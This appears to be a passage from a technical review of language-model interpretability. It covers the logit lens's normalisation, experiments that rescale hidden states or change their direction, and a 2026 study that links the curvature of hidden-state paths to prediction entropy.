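The logit lens normalises each hidden state before decoding it, which causes one such mismatch. In models where this step only divides the vector by its overall size, the vector's length has practically no effect on the result. The hidden states (3, 4) and (30, 40) produce the same list of words even though they are 45 apart. Rescaling each token's state by a different factor could therefore change every distance between states, and so the estimated dimension, without changing any of the lists.

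In the month task, Haim and McNamee rescaled hidden states to the average length for the target month or answer without changing their directions. This had almost no effect on the answer at any layer. When they instead changed only the direction of the last token's state, the answer shifted in the late layers as before.

The result for length is not very surprising, because these models normalise the hidden state before each block and again before the unembedding. The states for different months may also have had similar lengths already, in which case rescaling hardly changed them. In ordinary text, the direction of hidden states again mattered more. In the late layers, among tokens near the end of the passages, the angle between two states began to match the difference between the model's predictions, while the straight-line distance did not.

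King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026), in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, studied a different aspect of shape. They treated the hidden states of successive tokens at one layer as a path and measured how sharply it bends:

$$v_t = h_{t+1} - h_t, \qquad c_t = \arccos\frac{v_{t+1} \cdot v_t}{\|v_{t+1}\|\,\|v_t\|}$$

The angle $c_t$ is 0° where the path continues straight and 90° where it turns at a right angle. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, the model's next prediction tended to have higher entropy when the path had bent more sharply over the preceding three angles. The correlation peaked at about 0.15 in the middle layers, which accounts for only about 2% of the variance.

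They then moved single hidden states in the middle layers by a fifth of the distance to the next token's state, trying 300 directions for each token. When they moved a state along the directions of the path's recent steps, sharper bends went with higher entropy. When they used random directions, or the directions in which hidden states vary most overall, changes in curvature weren't reliably related to changes in entropy, though the entropy may still have changed.

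Even where the relation held, curvature may not be what changes the prediction. Moving a state along the path's recent steps brings it closer to or further from the states of the preceding tokens. This changes the state's content as well as the angle, and the change in content could explain the effect on the prediction.

King and colleagues also trained small GPT-2 models with a penalty on curvature in two middle layers. They evaluated only sentences where the training had changed the curvature as intended. Entropy fell slightly on all three test sets, while the loss on held-out text (the average surprisal) stayed about the same. This suggests that changing curvature can affect a model's confidence without affecting how well it predicts, so entropy and surprisal need not change together as they did across the texts in Llama.

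Both studies measured the models' final output rather than the list of tokens a lens decodes at an intermediate layer. Researchers have already done part of a suitable test by removing the first token's massive activation from Llama-3-8B, which largely eliminated the apparent compression in the middle layers. Applying a lens to the other tokens before and after the removal would show whether their readouts also changed.
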